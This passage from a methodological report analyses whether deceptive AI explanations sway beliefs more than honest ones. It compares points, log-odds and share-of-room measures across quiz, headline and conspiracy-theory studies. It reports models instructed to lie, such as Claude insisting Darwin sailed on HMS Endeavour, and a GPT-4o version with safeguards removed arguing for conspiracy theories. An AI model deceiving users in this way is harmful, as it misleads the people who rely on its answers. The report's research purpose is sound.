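If unequal starts fully account for the deceptive advantage, it should disappear among people who begin at the midpoint and reverse on claims that most people get wrong. Take a true claim that a person thinks is only 20% likely. With a likelihood ratio of 3, an honest explanation raises the belief by 22.9 points and a deceptive one lowers it by 12.3, the mirror image of the 80% example. The honest explanation also has more room on the scale and contradicts what the person thinks, and both would favour it here.

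If deceptive explanations still moved beliefs more when people started at the midpoint of the scale, the difference would need an explanation other than room to move, such as better arguments. If honest explanations moved beliefs more on true statements that most people doubt, that would be weaker evidence for the room-to-move explanation than it looks. Regression to the mean could also contribute, because unusually high or low first ratings tend to drift back on a second rating.

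The mechanisms make different predictions about how the gap arises.

| | End of the scale | Curvature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shows too little honest change | People whose belief would pass the end | Everyone who leans towards the truth, and more so the surer they are | People who already accept the verdict |
| Gap when explanations are weak | None, except close to the end | Very small | Can remain large |
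| Pattern in the ratings | Many ratings at the end and a smaller spread | Shorter movements by nearly everyone | Many people who do not move at all |
| Gap after conversion to log-odds | Remains, because the slider never recorded the lost movement | Disappears | Remains |

People who start between about 60 and 75 would be especially useful for telling the mechanisms apart, because a modest honest explanation would rarely take them past the end of the scale. Curvature with a likelihood ratio of 3 predicts that someone starting at 60 would move 21.8 points after the honest explanation and 26.7 points after the deceptive one (own calculation). A much larger gap, with many people not moving at all after the honest explanation, would suggest agreement. The mechanisms are much harder to separate at 95, because any of them could leave a rating unchanged.

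### When a change of scale removes the advantage

Whether one explanation changed beliefs more than another can depend on whether we measure the change in percentage points or log-odds. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained why this problem is general. An *interaction* occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another, for example when people forget faster after one kind of learning than after another. Researchers want to know how much information remains in memory, but they observe only how often people answer correctly. Loftus showed that the same scores can mean that forgetting after one kind of learning is faster than, equal to or slower than forgetting after the other, depending on how memory translates into correct answers.

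We can apply this to persuasion by scoring each rating by how far it agrees with the AI's verdict. If a person rates a true claim at 80, their agreement score is 80 for an honest explanation and 20 for a deceptive one. The table shows the earlier example, with a likelihood ratio of 3, on three scales (own calculation).

| Scale for agreement with the AI | Honest explanation | Deceptive explanation | Larger change |
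|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 80 to 92.3 (+12.3) | 20 to 42.9 (+22.9) | Deceptive |
| Log-odds | 1.39 to 2.48 (+1.10) | −1.39 to −0.29 (+1.10) | Neither |
| Odds | 4 to 12 (+8) | 0.25 to 0.75 (+0.5) | Honest |

All three scales put the four beliefs in the same order, but each gives a different result for which explanation changed beliefs more. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) calls an interaction *removable* if a change of scale can eliminate it. In the paper's example of a 100-kilometre drive, going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same increase in speed from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14.

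The exception is a crossover, where agreement with the deceptive verdict starts lower than agreement with the honest one and ends higher. If the honest side rises from 80 to 85 while the deceptive side rises from 20 to 90, the deceptive side has moved further on any scale that preserves the order of beliefs. The average ratings in the MIT headline study show no crossover. On the five-point scale, final agreement was higher with honest verdicts than with deceptive ones for both false headlines, at 4.39 against 2.64, and true headlines, at 3.77 against 3.64 (own calculation from the final averages).

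Wagenmakers and colleagues also warn about *borderline* cases, in which one factor seems to have no effect under one condition. When people start near the ceiling, a real effect can be too small to detect. So even if honest explanations produced no detectable change and deceptive ones produced a large one, a change of scale might still remove the difference.

Researchers often overlook the problem. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant interactions of this kind in one year's issues of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and classed only four as impossible to remove. They also gave 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, a questionnaire that included a removable interaction, and only four recognised it as removable.

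A removable advantage can still be a real difference in ratings. Deceptive explanations may move a slider by more points, but whether they have greater persuasive force depends on how that force translates into points.

### Why the midpoint is different

For a person who starts exactly at the midpoint, the choice of scale cannot change which explanation moved them more, as long as the scale treats "true" and "false" symmetrically. Symmetry here means that 70% agreement that a claim is true represents the same strength of belief as 70% agreement that it is false. The proof takes four steps:

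1. A person at 50 agrees equally with both verdicts, so both explanations start from the same value.
2. Suppose the honest explanation would raise agreement with its verdict to 65, and the deceptive one would raise agreement with its verdict to 70.
3. Any rescaling that preserves the order of beliefs gives 70 a higher value than 65.
4. Subtracting the same starting value from both leaves the deceptive change larger.

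The same steps work for any other pair of end points. Rescaling can change the size of the difference between the explanations, but not which one persuades more. When belief starts at 80, the proof fails at the first step, because agreement starts at 80 for one verdict and 20 for the other.

The scale used to measure belief must treat movement toward "true" and toward "false" symmetrically. The odds that a claim is true don't, because they squeeze every belief below 50% into the range from 0 to 1. A rise from 50% to 65% changes the odds by 0.86, while a fall from 50% to 30% changes them by only 0.57, even though the fall is larger in percentage points. A slider could have the same problem if people needed much more conviction to choose "definitely false" than "definitely true".

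The argument also applies to one person at a time, and it can fail for group averages. Suppose everyone in two groups starts at 50. An honest explanation moves everyone in the first group by 12 points. A deceptive explanation moves a quarter of the second group by 44 points and the rest not at all, for an average of 11. The honest explanation produces the larger average change in points, but the deceptive one produces the larger average change in log-odds (0.69 versus 0.49, own calculation), because log-odds give extra weight to movements that end near certainty.

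In the first conspiracy-theory study by Costello and colleagues, the average starting belief was about 55, and the AI moved people by similar average amounts in both directions. But 16% of those who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Small shifts were more common among those who heard arguments for their theory. The arguments against conspiracy theories could therefore look more persuasive on a scale that gave large movements more weight, and less persuasive on one that gave them less.

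Comparing averages avoids this problem if everyone starts at the midpoint and, for every distance up to the end of the scale, one explanation moves more people at least that far than the other does. That explanation then has the larger average change on every symmetric scale that preserves the order of beliefs (own derivation).

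## How the choice of outcome measure changes the answer

Researchers measure persuasion in at least eight ways, and the choice of measure can change whether honest or deceptive explanations did better. This is mostly because the measures account for the starting belief differently. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, honest persuasion is more than 40 points ahead on one measure, while deceptive persuasion is slightly ahead on another.

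### Scoring one person

Suppose a person rates the true claim about lightning at 80 out of 100, an honest explanation raises the rating to 90, and a deceptive one lowers it to 60. The table shows both changes scored in six ways (own calculation). In the formulas, d is +1 when the AI argues that the claim is true and −1 when it argues that the claim is false.

| Measure | Formula | Honest | Deceptive |
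|---|---|---|---|
| Raw change towards the AI | d × (after − before) | 10 | 20 |
| Absolute change | Size of (after − before), ignoring its sign | 10 | 20 |
| Share of room | Raw change towards the AI ÷ room | 50% | 25% |
| Log-odds change | d × (log-odds after − log-odds before) | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Compliance | 1 if the final answer matches the AI's verdict, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Crossing the midpoint | 1 if the belief changes sides, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

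Raw change, share of room and log-odds change each fit a different rule for how beliefs move, and each can mislead when people follow one of the other rules. Raw change is the fair measure if an explanation moves everyone by the same number of points. Share of room is fair if people move a fixed fraction of the way towards the AI's verdict. Log-odds change is fair if people multiply their odds by the strength of the evidence, as Bayes' theorem requires.

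Education researchers call share of room "normalized gain." The physicist Richard Hake used it to compare classes that began a course with different test scores. When applied to beliefs, it can overcorrect for differences in room. In the earlier example of a Bayesian reasoner who starts 80% sure, the honest explanation moved belief by 12.3 of 20 available points, and an equally strong deceptive one moved it by 22.9 of 80. The shares are 62% and 29%, so the honest explanation looks about twice as persuasive (own calculation).

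Share of room also gives extreme or undefined values near the ends of the scale. A drop from 95 to 85 after an honest explanation counts as −200%, and someone who starts at 100 has no score.

Log-odds are very sensitive near the ends of the rating scale. A move from 98 to 99 counts about as much as a move from 50 to 67, so a tiny slider movement near an end can count for more than a real change of mind near the middle. Ratings of 0 and 100 have infinite log-odds, so researchers have to move them inwards before calculating anything, and the distance they choose can affect the result.

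Absolute change counts movement away from the AI's verdict, and random variation between two ratings, as the AI's effect. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people to rate 24 factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. In 19.3% of cases, people moved away from the AI's position, sometimes because they had misread it.

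Wu and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of belief change. *Belief shift* is the raw change towards the AI's position. *Belief switch* is whether a belief crosses the midpoint of the scale. Their scale ran from −50 to 50 and did not allow zero, so a switch occurs when the first and second ratings have opposite signs.

Highly confident responses moved beliefs 3.4 points further towards the AI than hesitant ones did, but they did not reliably produce more switches. Responses in a neutral tone moved beliefs 5.8 points further than hesitant ones and roughly doubled the odds of a switch.

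Crossing the midpoint is a useful measure when a decision depends on which side a person takes, such as whether to share a headline. But it ignores distance, so a move from 49 to 51 counts while a move from 95 to 52 does not. In this experiment, 21.0% of responses crossed to the AI's side, and another 37.7% moved towards the AI without crossing (summed here from two published categories).

Counting switches also leaves unequal room for persuasion, because only people who start out disagreeing with the AI can switch to its side. Participants began on the right side of the factual claims 63.3% of the time. The AI always answered those claims correctly, so it could switch people in only 36.7% of cases, while a deceptive AI could have done so in 63.3% (own calculation). Counting only people who start out disagreeing with the AI removes this imbalance but creates another, because people who are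 right may hold their beliefs more firmly than people who are wrong. Stronger starting beliefs reduced both shifts and switches.

### Scoring groups

The *compliance rate* is the share of people whose final answer is the one the AI argued for, including those who would have given that answer anyway. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, the control group scored 70.2%, so a persuader with no influence would have a compliance rate of 70.2% when arguing for the right answers and 29.8% when arguing for the wrong ones. Compliance is still a sound way to compare two persuaders who argue for the same answer, because the baseline is the same for both. Liu and colleagues used it mainly for that purpose.

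The *difference from a control group* is the average result with the AI minus the average result without it. This measure removes the head start and avoids asking people for a first rating that they might then feel reluctant to change. It does not correct for unequal room to move beliefs, and it works only if the AI is the sole difference between the control group and the others.

*Discernment* (ratings of true claims minus ratings of false ones) shows whether an AI leaves people better or worse at telling the two apart. If an AI makes people doubt everything equally, their discernment stays the same even though their belief in true claims has fallen. Discernment can have unequal room to move, too. If claims are rated from 0 to 100, discernment can run from −100 to 100, so people who start at 30 can gain 70 points or lose 130.

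### The quiz experiment

In February 2025, Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 people in the United States to take a quiz or act as persuaders. They analysed 354 quiz takers who chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, 353 who chatted with a human, and 180 who worked alone. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders won £10 bonuses, twice the basic fee.

The ten questions in each quiz came from three sets of 18. Trivia questions asked whether a statement was true. "Illusion" questions mostly paired a real answer with an invented one, such as New Zealand and "New Tasmania". Forecasting questions asked about events two weeks ahead, such as whether the temperature in New York would be higher.

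Claude's instructions allowed it to lie. In one chat, it insisted that Darwin had sailed on HMS Endeavour and that the Beagle was Captain Cook's ship. Quiz takers knew only that their partner's input might or might not be helpful. The same partner gave them both honest and deceptive advice, so an obvious lie could make them distrust later honest advice. At first, quiz takers went along with Claude about 13 percentage points more often than with human persuaders, and this gap shrank by about one point per question.

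The 2026 revision of the paper adds a second study, in which 374 people chatted with DeepSeek v3 and 185 worked alone. This study replaced the forecasting questions with questions about finance and conspiracy theories.

Both models raised accuracy when they argued for right answers and lowered it when they argued for wrong ones. Claude achieved higher compliance than the human persuaders in both cases, while DeepSeek did so only when it was deceptive.

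### Both datasets under each measure

The next table applies the measures to the quiz and to the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues at MIT. Paired figures show honest persuasion first and deceptive persuasion second. The starting point for the quiz is the control group's accuracy. For the headlines, it is the reconstructed average first rating, which was 1.98 for false headlines and 3.27 for true ones. The final headline ratings are the published averages. Both sets of ratings are converted so that 0% is the wrong end of the slider and 100% is the right end. The changes, shares and log-odds are this report's calculations, except for the published point changes for Claude and the human persuaders.

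| Data | Start | Accuracy afterwards | Final agreement with persuader | Change in points | Share of room | Log-odds change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz, Claude | 70.2% | 82.4% / 55.1% | 88.6% / 45.7% | 12.2 / 15.1 | 41% / 22% | 0.69 / 0.65 |
| Quiz, paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% / 62.4% | 85.1% / 35.4% | 7.8 / 7.8 | 26% / 11% | 0.41 / 0.35 |
| Quiz, DeepSeek | 75.3% | 83.6% / 57.8% | 83.6% / 42.2% | 8.3 / 17.5 | 34% / 23% | 0.51 / 0.80 |
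| False headlines | 75.5% | 84.8% / 59.0% | 84.8% / 41.0% | 9.3 / 16.5 | 38% / 22% | 0.59 / 0.76 |
| True headlines | 56.8% | 69.3% / 34.0% | 69.3% / 66.0% | 12.5 / 22.8 | 29% / 40% | 0.54 / 0.93 |

With Claude, honest persuasion wins on compliance, loses on change in points, wins on share of room and roughly ties on log-odds.

Honest persuasion's lead in compliance comes entirely from what people already knew. If we score agreement by which answers were correct, people agreed with honest persuasion 82.4% of the time and with deceptive persuasion 44.9% of the time, a gap of 37.5 points. With a persuader who had no influence, the gap would have been 40.4 points, because people would have chosen the right answer 70.2% of the time and the wrong one 29.8% of the time. Claude's deceptive persuasion therefore narrowed the gap slightly (own calculation).

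Deceptive persuasion's lead in points is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the sizes of the two changes (p = 0.154). Their test appears to treat the control group's score as exact. If we allow for sampling error in that score and treat the errors as independent, we calculate a 95% interval for the difference from about 4 points in favour of honest persuasion to about 9 points in favour of deceptive persuasion.

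With DeepSeek, deceptive explanations move beliefs more than honest ones when the change is measured in log-odds (0.80 against 0.51), but honest explanations still move beliefs further as a share of the room available. If DeepSeek's scores varied about as much as Claude's, the log-odds gap of 0.29 has a margin of error of slightly more than 0.3, so this lead isn't secure either (own calculation).

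Two features of the data make small differences in log-odds hard to trust. The first is averaging over easy and hard questions. Suppose people answer half the questions correctly 50% of the time and the other half 90% of the time. Suppose also that honest persuasion raises the log-odds of a correct answer by exactly 1 on every question, and deceptive persuasion lowers them by exactly 1. Calculated from the overall averages, the changes are 0.86 for honest persuasion and 0.77 for deceptive persuasion (own calculation). Averaging could easily produce the small difference for Claude, which was 0.69 for honest persuasion and 0.65 for deceptive.

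The groups also differed in how long they had to spend on each question. People who took the quiz alone could move on after 20 seconds, but everyone with a persuader had to spend at least two minutes. Extra time to think, or to look up answers against the rules, would raise accuracy whichever side the persuader took. If it raised accuracy by even 2 percentage points, the fair starting point for Claude would be 72.2%, and the log-odds changes would be 0.59 for honest and 0.75 for deceptive persuasion (own calculation).

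Log-odds are more informative when Claude and the human persuaders argue for the same answer. In statistical models that adjusted for each question's difficulty, Claude's log-odds advantage over the humans was 0.43 for honest persuasion and 0.49 for deceptive persuasion. On the 42 questions that between 10% and 90% of the control group answered correctly, its advantage in compliance rate was 2.7 points for honest persuasion and 9.7 points for deceptive persuasion. Compliance rates make Claude look especially good at deception, mostly because honest persuaders had little room to increase compliance.

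### Why compliance and accuracy differ

When Claude argued honestly, compliance was 88.6% but accuracy was 82.4%. The two measures are identical for trivia and illusion questions, where following an honest persuader means choosing the right answer. They can differ for forecasting questions, because nobody knew the right answers during the quiz. Liu and colleagues gave persuaders the trend over the previous two weeks and counted an answer as compliant with honest persuasion if it followed that trend. They scored accuracy later, once the outcomes were known.

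The trend pointed to the correct answer on 14 of the 18 forecasting questions. On the other four, a quiz taker who followed an "honest" persuader counted as complying but answered wrongly. Because forecasting questions made up about a third of the quiz, the overall gap of 6.2 points implies a gap of about 19 points on those questions. Four mismatches in 18 could produce a gap of up to 22 points, enough to explain it (own calculation).

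### Different questions, different winners

If deceptive explanations persuade more because they have more room to move beliefs, their advantage in points should be largest on questions that most people get right. The published text doesn't give accuracy for each type of question, but its other figures allow a rough estimate.

Without the forecasting questions, compliance with Claude was 94.0% for honest persuasion and 40.0% for deceptive persuasion. The researchers report that honest persuasion raised accuracy by about 14 points and deceptive persuasion lowered it by about 19, which implies that the control group's accuracy was about 79.5%. Trivia and illusion questions made up two thirds of the average quiz, so the forecasting results can be calculated by subtraction. For DeepSeek, compliance on trivia and illusion questions was 91.9% for honest persuasion and 34.7% for deceptive persuasion.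 The table (own calculations) assumes that the second control group did as well on these questions as the first.

| Questions | Persuader | Start | Change in points, honest / deceptive | Log-odds change, honest / deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Claude | 52% | 8 / 6 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Trivia and illusion | Claude | 79.5% | 14 / 19 | 1.4 / 1.0 |
| Trivia and illusion | DeepSeek | 79.5% | 12 / 14 | 1.1 / 0.7 |
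| Finance and conspiracy | DeepSeek | 67% | 0 / 24 | 0.0 / 1.0 |

The results with Claude fit the prediction. Deception had no advantage on forecasting questions, where people started close to 50%, but had an advantage of about 5 points on trivia and illusion questions, where they started much higher. But the forecasting comparison is imperfect because the four misleading trends reduce the measured effect of persuasion.

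The finance and conspiracy questions don't fit the idea that deception only has more room to move beliefs. People started with lower scores on them than on trivia, yet deception had by far its largest advantage there, and honest persuasion achieved almost nothing. The exact figures depend on the borrowed control score. If the second control group scored 3 points higher on trivia and illusion questions than the first, the changes on finance and conspiracy would be about 6 points for honest persuasion and 18 for deceptive persuasion, still a clear lead for deception.

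A ceiling effect might explain part of this, because an average of 67% can combine claims that almost everyone judges correctly, such as that the Moon landings were real, with obscure ones, such as that the Dalai Lama received a six-figure US government salary in the 1960s. People may also resist an AI that tells them a conspiracy theory is true, even when it is. The difference between Claude and DeepSeek in overall log-odds seems to come from the questions, not the models. On the questions both studies used, honest persuasion changes log-odds more than deceptive persuasion with both models.

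Removing easy questions can also change which kind of persuasion has the larger effect. In Liu and colleagues' full quiz, deceptive persuasion by Claude changed accuracy more than honest persuasion did. In a planned check, they dropped the 12 questions that more than 90% of the control group had answered correctly. On the remaining questions, honest persuasion raised accuracy by 15.3 points and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 10.9. On the 12 dropped questions, honest persuasion raised accuracy by about 1 point and deceptive persuasion lowered it by about 30 (own calculation).

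With the easiest questions removed, the control group must have scored about 63%. From that baseline, honest persuasion produced about 41% of the change in accuracy it could have, and deceptive persuasion 17%. The log-odds changes were about 0.75 and 0.45 (own calculation). Honest persuasion therefore had the larger effect on every one of these measures.

Selecting questions by their control scores exaggerates this reversal somewhat. Each question had only about 33 control answers, so some questions probably passed 90% by luck, and removing them makes the control group look worse on the rest. But the control scores on the 12 removed questions would have to be about 8 points too high on average to erase the honest lead in points (own calculation). That seems unlikely, because the quiz included questions as easy as whether Alexander Hamilton was a Founding Father or a Formula One driver.

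### The headline data

For false headlines, the answer again depends on the measure. Honest explanations moved beliefs 38% of the available distance and deceptive ones 22%, but deceptive explanations produced the larger change in points and in log-odds. The figures are close to those for DeepSeek, where people started with almost the same beliefs.

Deceptive explanations have their strongest result on true headlines. There they produced 40% of the belief change that was possible, compared with 29% for honest explanations, and they shifted log-odds by 0.93, compared with 0.54. Honest explanations lead only in final agreement, by about 3 points.

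The log-odds results depend on how we read the study's inconsistent tables. Under the less likely reading, in which average first ratings differed between the two kinds of explanation, honest explanations lead slightly on false headlines, 0.56 to 0.48. Deceptive ones still lead on true headlines, 0.69 to 0.57, but by less than under the more likely reading (own calculation).

Discernment is belief in true headlines minus belief in false ones. Honest explanations raised it from 1.29 points to 2.16, while deceptive ones lowered it to −0.28, meaning people believed the false headlines slightly more than the true ones. Deceptive explanations moved discernment much further, by 1.57 points compared with 0.87. As a share of the distance it could have moved in each direction, the effects were similar, at 30% for deceptive explanations and 32% for honest ones (own calculation).

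Comparing final ratings with those of the verdict-only group better isolates the effect of the reasons, and it doesn't require reconstructing starting beliefs. On false headlines, reasons added 0.13 in log-odds to the effect of an honest verdict and 0.27 to that of a deceptive one. On true headlines, they added 0.17 and 0.27 (own calculation). This suggests that the deceptive reasons may have been somewhat more persuasive, but the differences of 0.14 and 0.10 are small relative to the sampling error and could easily be zero.

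### Is the starting point a confound or part of the effect?

One could reasonably object that correcting for the starting point removes a real advantage, since a deceptive chatbot would also have more room to move beliefs outside the laboratory.

The raw change in correct answers is the right measure for predicting harm. In the full quiz, Claude's honest persuasion added about 12 correct answers per 100 questions, and its deceptive persuasion removed about 15. Every extra mistake harms someone who acts on those answers, whatever made the mistake possible. Dividing each change by the room beliefs had to move would hide part of that harm.

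But such a prediction needs a realistic mix of claims. Leaving out 12 easy questions reversed which kind of persuasion had the larger effect. If deceptive AI mostly targets obscure claims, results from tests of well-known facts will overstate how much the damage it can do exceeds what honest AI can repair.

People's initial beliefs can confound comparisons of deceptive and honest explanations. If a study tests only true claims that most people already believe, deceptive explanations can shift beliefs more simply because they have more room to do so. That result wouldn't show that deception is inherently more persuasive, and it might not hold for true claims that most people doubt, where honest explanations have more room.

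An honest explanation that corrects a popular myth also contradicts what people believe. If contradiction produces the advantage, any explanation that contradicts its readers should share it. The advantage would then not be specific to deception, even if deception works by contradicting people.

| Question | Suitable measure | How to treat the starting belief |
|---|---|---|
| How many more people will give a wrong answer? | Difference from a control group in accuracy | Part of the effect |
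| How many people will change sides? | Crossing the midpoint, counted over everyone | Part of the effect |
| Will people become worse at telling true from false? | Change in discernment | Part of the effect |
| Which of two persuaders is better at arguing for the same answer? | Compliance rate, or log-odds if many people already agree | The same for both |
| Is deceptive text more persuasive than honest text? | Log-odds change and share of room, reported together | A confound |

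Absolute change is useful for measuring how unstable beliefs are, but it doesn't answer any of these questions well.

Log-odds change and share of room should be reported together because they use different assumptions about how people revise beliefs. Both measures favour deceptive explanations on true headlines, so that result depends less on either assumption. They disagree on false headlines and in the DeepSeek quiz, and the published averages are not enough to tell which measure is right.

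## Experiments that equalize starting beliefs

When honest and deceptive explanations have the same room to move beliefs, the kind that produces the larger raw change also covers the larger share of that room. Researchers can equalize the room before collecting data by recruiting suitable people, choosing suitable claims or changing what the AI has to argue.

### Recruiting people who are unsure

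Costello and colleagues ran their conspiracy-theory experiments on undecided people. A language model screened each participant's description of their chosen theory and rejected anyone who sounded like a firm believer or a firm sceptic, though participants could try once more. The researchers then kept only people whose first belief rating fell between 25 and 75. The AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Because nearly all the theories were false, arguing for one was usually deceptive and arguing against it was usually honest.

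The first three studies analysed data from 2,724 people and used GPT-4o. The first used a version with its safeguards trained away, the second used the standard model, and the third told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows how far belief moved towards the AI's side. The shares of room are this report's calculations and assume that the average starting belief was 55 in all three studies, as it was in the first.

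| Study | People | Change in points, honest / deceptive | Share of room, honest / deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safeguards removed | 1,092 | 12.1 / 13.6 | 22% / 30% |
| 2: standard model | 814 | 12.9 / 11.9 | 23% / 26% |
| 3: accurate arguments only | 818 | 11.0 / 4.6 | 20% / 10% |

In the first two studies, the difference between honest and deceptive arguments was not statistically significant, and the samples were large enough to rule out a big difference. Combining the two studies gives deception an advantage of 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 2.2 (own calculation, weighting each study by its precision). In the MIT headline study by Danry and colleagues, deceptive explanations moved people about 1.74 times as far as honest ones. The same ratio in these two studies would have given deception an advantage of about 9 points.

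This is hard to reconcile with the MIT result on true headlines, where deceptive explanations still had a larger effect even though the average rating also started near the middle. One possible reason is that the MIT average combined people who believed a headline with people who rejected it, while Costello and colleagues kept each individual's starting belief near the middle.

The unsure participants' starting point was not perfectly balanced either, because at 55 a deceptive argument had 45 points of room and an honest one had 55. As a share of the available room, deception moved beliefs more by 8 percentage points in the first study, with an interval of roughly 3 to 13, and by 3 points in the second, with an interval that includes zero (own calculation). Deception may therefore still have a small advantage among unsure people.

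Participants also rated the deceptive arguments more highly. In the first study, they rated how much new information the AI gave them at 6.15 out of 10 when it argued for the theory and 5.14 when it argued against it. They rated the strength of its arguments at 4.11 and 3.84 out of 5, respectively. The gaps were similar in the second study. Danry and colleagues had suggested novelty as one reason deceptive explanations persuade more, but in these studies the deceptive side seemed more novel and still moved people only about as far as the honest side did.

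When the model could use only accurate arguments, the honest side was clearly more persuasive. Part of its lead came from conversations in which the model abandoned the theory it was supposed to promote. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers limited the comparison to theories that the model would argue both for and against, and the honest side still led by 3.2 points (interval 0.2 to 6.1).

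A fourth study replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote a theory. Across the models, the researchers again found that honest conversations did not consistently shift belief ratings more than deceptive ones. But honest conversations greatly improved the mock social media posts participants wrote about their theory, while deceptive conversations had little effect on the posts.

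### Do honest arguments produce more large changes?

In the first study, 16% of people shifted by at least 40 points after honest arguments, compared with 7% after deceptive ones. Costello and colleagues say the truth may have an advantage in producing large or lasting changes.

Unequal room for beliefs to move could produce the same pattern. People who started above 60 couldn't rise by 40 points, and those who started below 40 couldn't fall by that much. Since the average starting belief was 55, more people probably lacked room for a 40-point rise than for a 40-point fall.

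The published effect sizes allow a rough estimate of where people started. A rise of 13.6 points equalled 1.19 standard deviations of the starting ratings, so one standard deviation was about 11.4 points. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of people started above 60 and about a tenth started below 40. Among people who had 40 points of room, about 18% would then have moved that far after honest arguments and 10% after deceptive ones (own calculation).

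Some of the remaining gap arises because equal changes in points are not equal changes in log-odds. A fall from 55 to 15 changes the log-odds by 1.94, while a rise from 55 to 95 changes them by 2.74. A rise of 1.94 would end at about 89, so a fairer comparison would be between 40-point falls and 34-point rises (own calculation). Costello and colleagues share their data, so anyone could make this comparison or repeat the original one with only people who started at exactly 50. Until someone does, the 16% and 7% are weak evidence that large changes are more often toward the truth.

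### What recruiting unsure people costs

People who are unsure about a claim have less knowledge to test an argument against. An experiment that excludes everyone with a firm view gives deceptive and honest explanations equal room to move beliefs, but it also excludes the people most able to recognize a false explanation and those who most need a true one.

Costello and colleagues also tested conversations, in which the AI could answer each person's doubts, rather than single explanations like those in the MIT study. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025) that a conversation with GPT-4o moved political opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6 for a 200-word message. If conversation helps honest arguments more than deceptive ones, or the reverse, their relative persuasiveness could be different in single explanations.

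The conspiracy experiments had no group that rated a theory twice without any persuasion in between. The researchers left it out because earlier experiments with this method had found almost no change in such groups. But if ratings rose by 1 point on their own, the measured effect of deceptive arguments would be 1 point too large and that of honest arguments 1 point too small, which would create a 2-point gap. A drift of less than a point could therefore have produced the whole 1.5-point difference in the first study.

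### Choosing claims in advance

Researchers can also equalize starting beliefs by selecting claims instead of people. In *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation*, Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues (2021) warn that the choice of headlines can strongly affect a study's outcome, and that researchers' own biases can easily shape that choice. They recommend testing headlines on other people first, and give ratings of 224 true and false headlines about US politics and COVID-19 as an example. An experimenter could use such ratings to keep only the headlines near the midpoint.

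An Italian survey, *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, shows one way to equalize starting beliefs. In the first round of pretesting, 60 volunteers classified headlines about the war in Ukraine, climate change and vaccinations as real or fake. The share who were right ranged from 57% to 95%. The researchers kept headlines that 50% to 75% of people had classified correctly and revised the others.

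That range was meant to make the headlines similarly difficult, and it did, but it would not give honest and deceptive explanations equal room to change answers. If 75% of people classify a headline correctly, a deceptive explanation can change the answers of three times as many people as an honest one. Equal room requires a range that extends equally far on both sides of 50%, for example from 40% to 60%. Such a range also needs more volunteers, because if half the population would classify a headline correctly, the share in a sample of 60 can easily fall anywhere between 37% and 63% (own calculation).

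Experiments can give honest and deceptive explanations equal room to move beliefs, even with claims that don't start near the midpoint, by using true and false claims that start out equally credible. *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026) used six pretested headlines, chosen so that the real and fake ones seemed about equally credible. Suppose a true headline and a false one both start at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Honest explanations can raise belief in the true headline by up to 3 points and lower belief in the false one by up to 1. Deceptive explanations can lower belief in the true headline by up to 1 point and raise belief in the false one by up to 3, so both kinds have 4 points of room in total.

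Matching the starting ratings this way also solves the problem of choosing a scale. Honest and deceptive explanations each push one headline up from 2 and one down from 2, so if they are equally persuasive, their average changes will be equal in points, in log-odds or on any other scale (own derivation). This requires the whole distribution of starting ratings to match, not only the average.

Equalizing starting beliefs requires an unusual set of claims. People are normally good at telling true news from false, so researchers must choose true headlines that sound doubtful, false ones that sound plausible, or both. An advantage for deception on such headlines might not carry over to ordinary news. Both headline studies examined how people judge news without an AI's help, so they provide a method for testing AI explanations but no results about them.

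### Facts that people cannot check

Economists who study lying often use sender-receiver experiments, in which one person knows something and another decides whether to believe what they are told. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) asked 100 students to record two 30-second videos each. For one, the student saw a headline and picture from the *New York Times* and described the event. For the other, the student saw a blank screen and could make up an event. Each student could earn $10 by convincing a viewer that the event was real.

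The researchers then recruited 193 viewers online. Each viewer watched 20 of the 200 videos, knew that half of the full set were true, and could earn money by guessing correctly. They believed the true videos 56% of the time and the false ones 52% of the time.

Two features of the design give honest and deceptive senders equal room to move beliefs. Telling viewers that half the videos are true gives them a reason to start at 50%. Both kinds of sender also want viewers to answer "true", so they push beliefs towards the same end of the scale and would have equal room even if viewers started at 70%.

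Viewers believed true videos slightly more often than false ones, but the gap was much smaller than the senders expected. The senders predicted that viewers would believe 67% of their true videos and 51% of their false ones. But the senders were people, and viewers could also judge their faces and voices, so the percentages are weak evidence about written AI explanations. Some viewers may also have recognized the events, which were real news.

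An AI version could use facts that nobody outside the experiment knows, such as the contents of a sealed box. But readers would then have no background knowledge to help them catch a lie. If false explanations usually fail because they clash with what people know, this design would make deception look more effective than it is for ordinary facts.

### Contradicting people who are right and people who are wrong

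In all the designs so far, at least some people hear an AI that agrees with the way they lean. Jones and colleagues avoid this by comparing conversations in which the AI always argued against the participant's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Participants first answered 30 reasoning questions and rated their confidence in each answer, then discussed five of the questions with the AI.

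Suppose one person is 90% confident in a wrong answer and another is 90% confident in a right one. An honest argument to the first and a deceptive argument to the second have equal room to move beliefs, and both contradict what the listener believes. If the deceptive argument still persuades more, neither extra room nor disagreement with the listener can explain the difference.

The planned comparison used each student's least confident answers, which had an average confidence of 21% in the first experiment (0% meant completely unsure). Students adopted the AI's answer 76% of the time when it was honest and 82% when it was deceptive, and their confidence moved towards the AI's answer by 29 and 37 points respectively. The difference was not significant. A second experiment, which gave no feedback on the answers, also found no significant difference.

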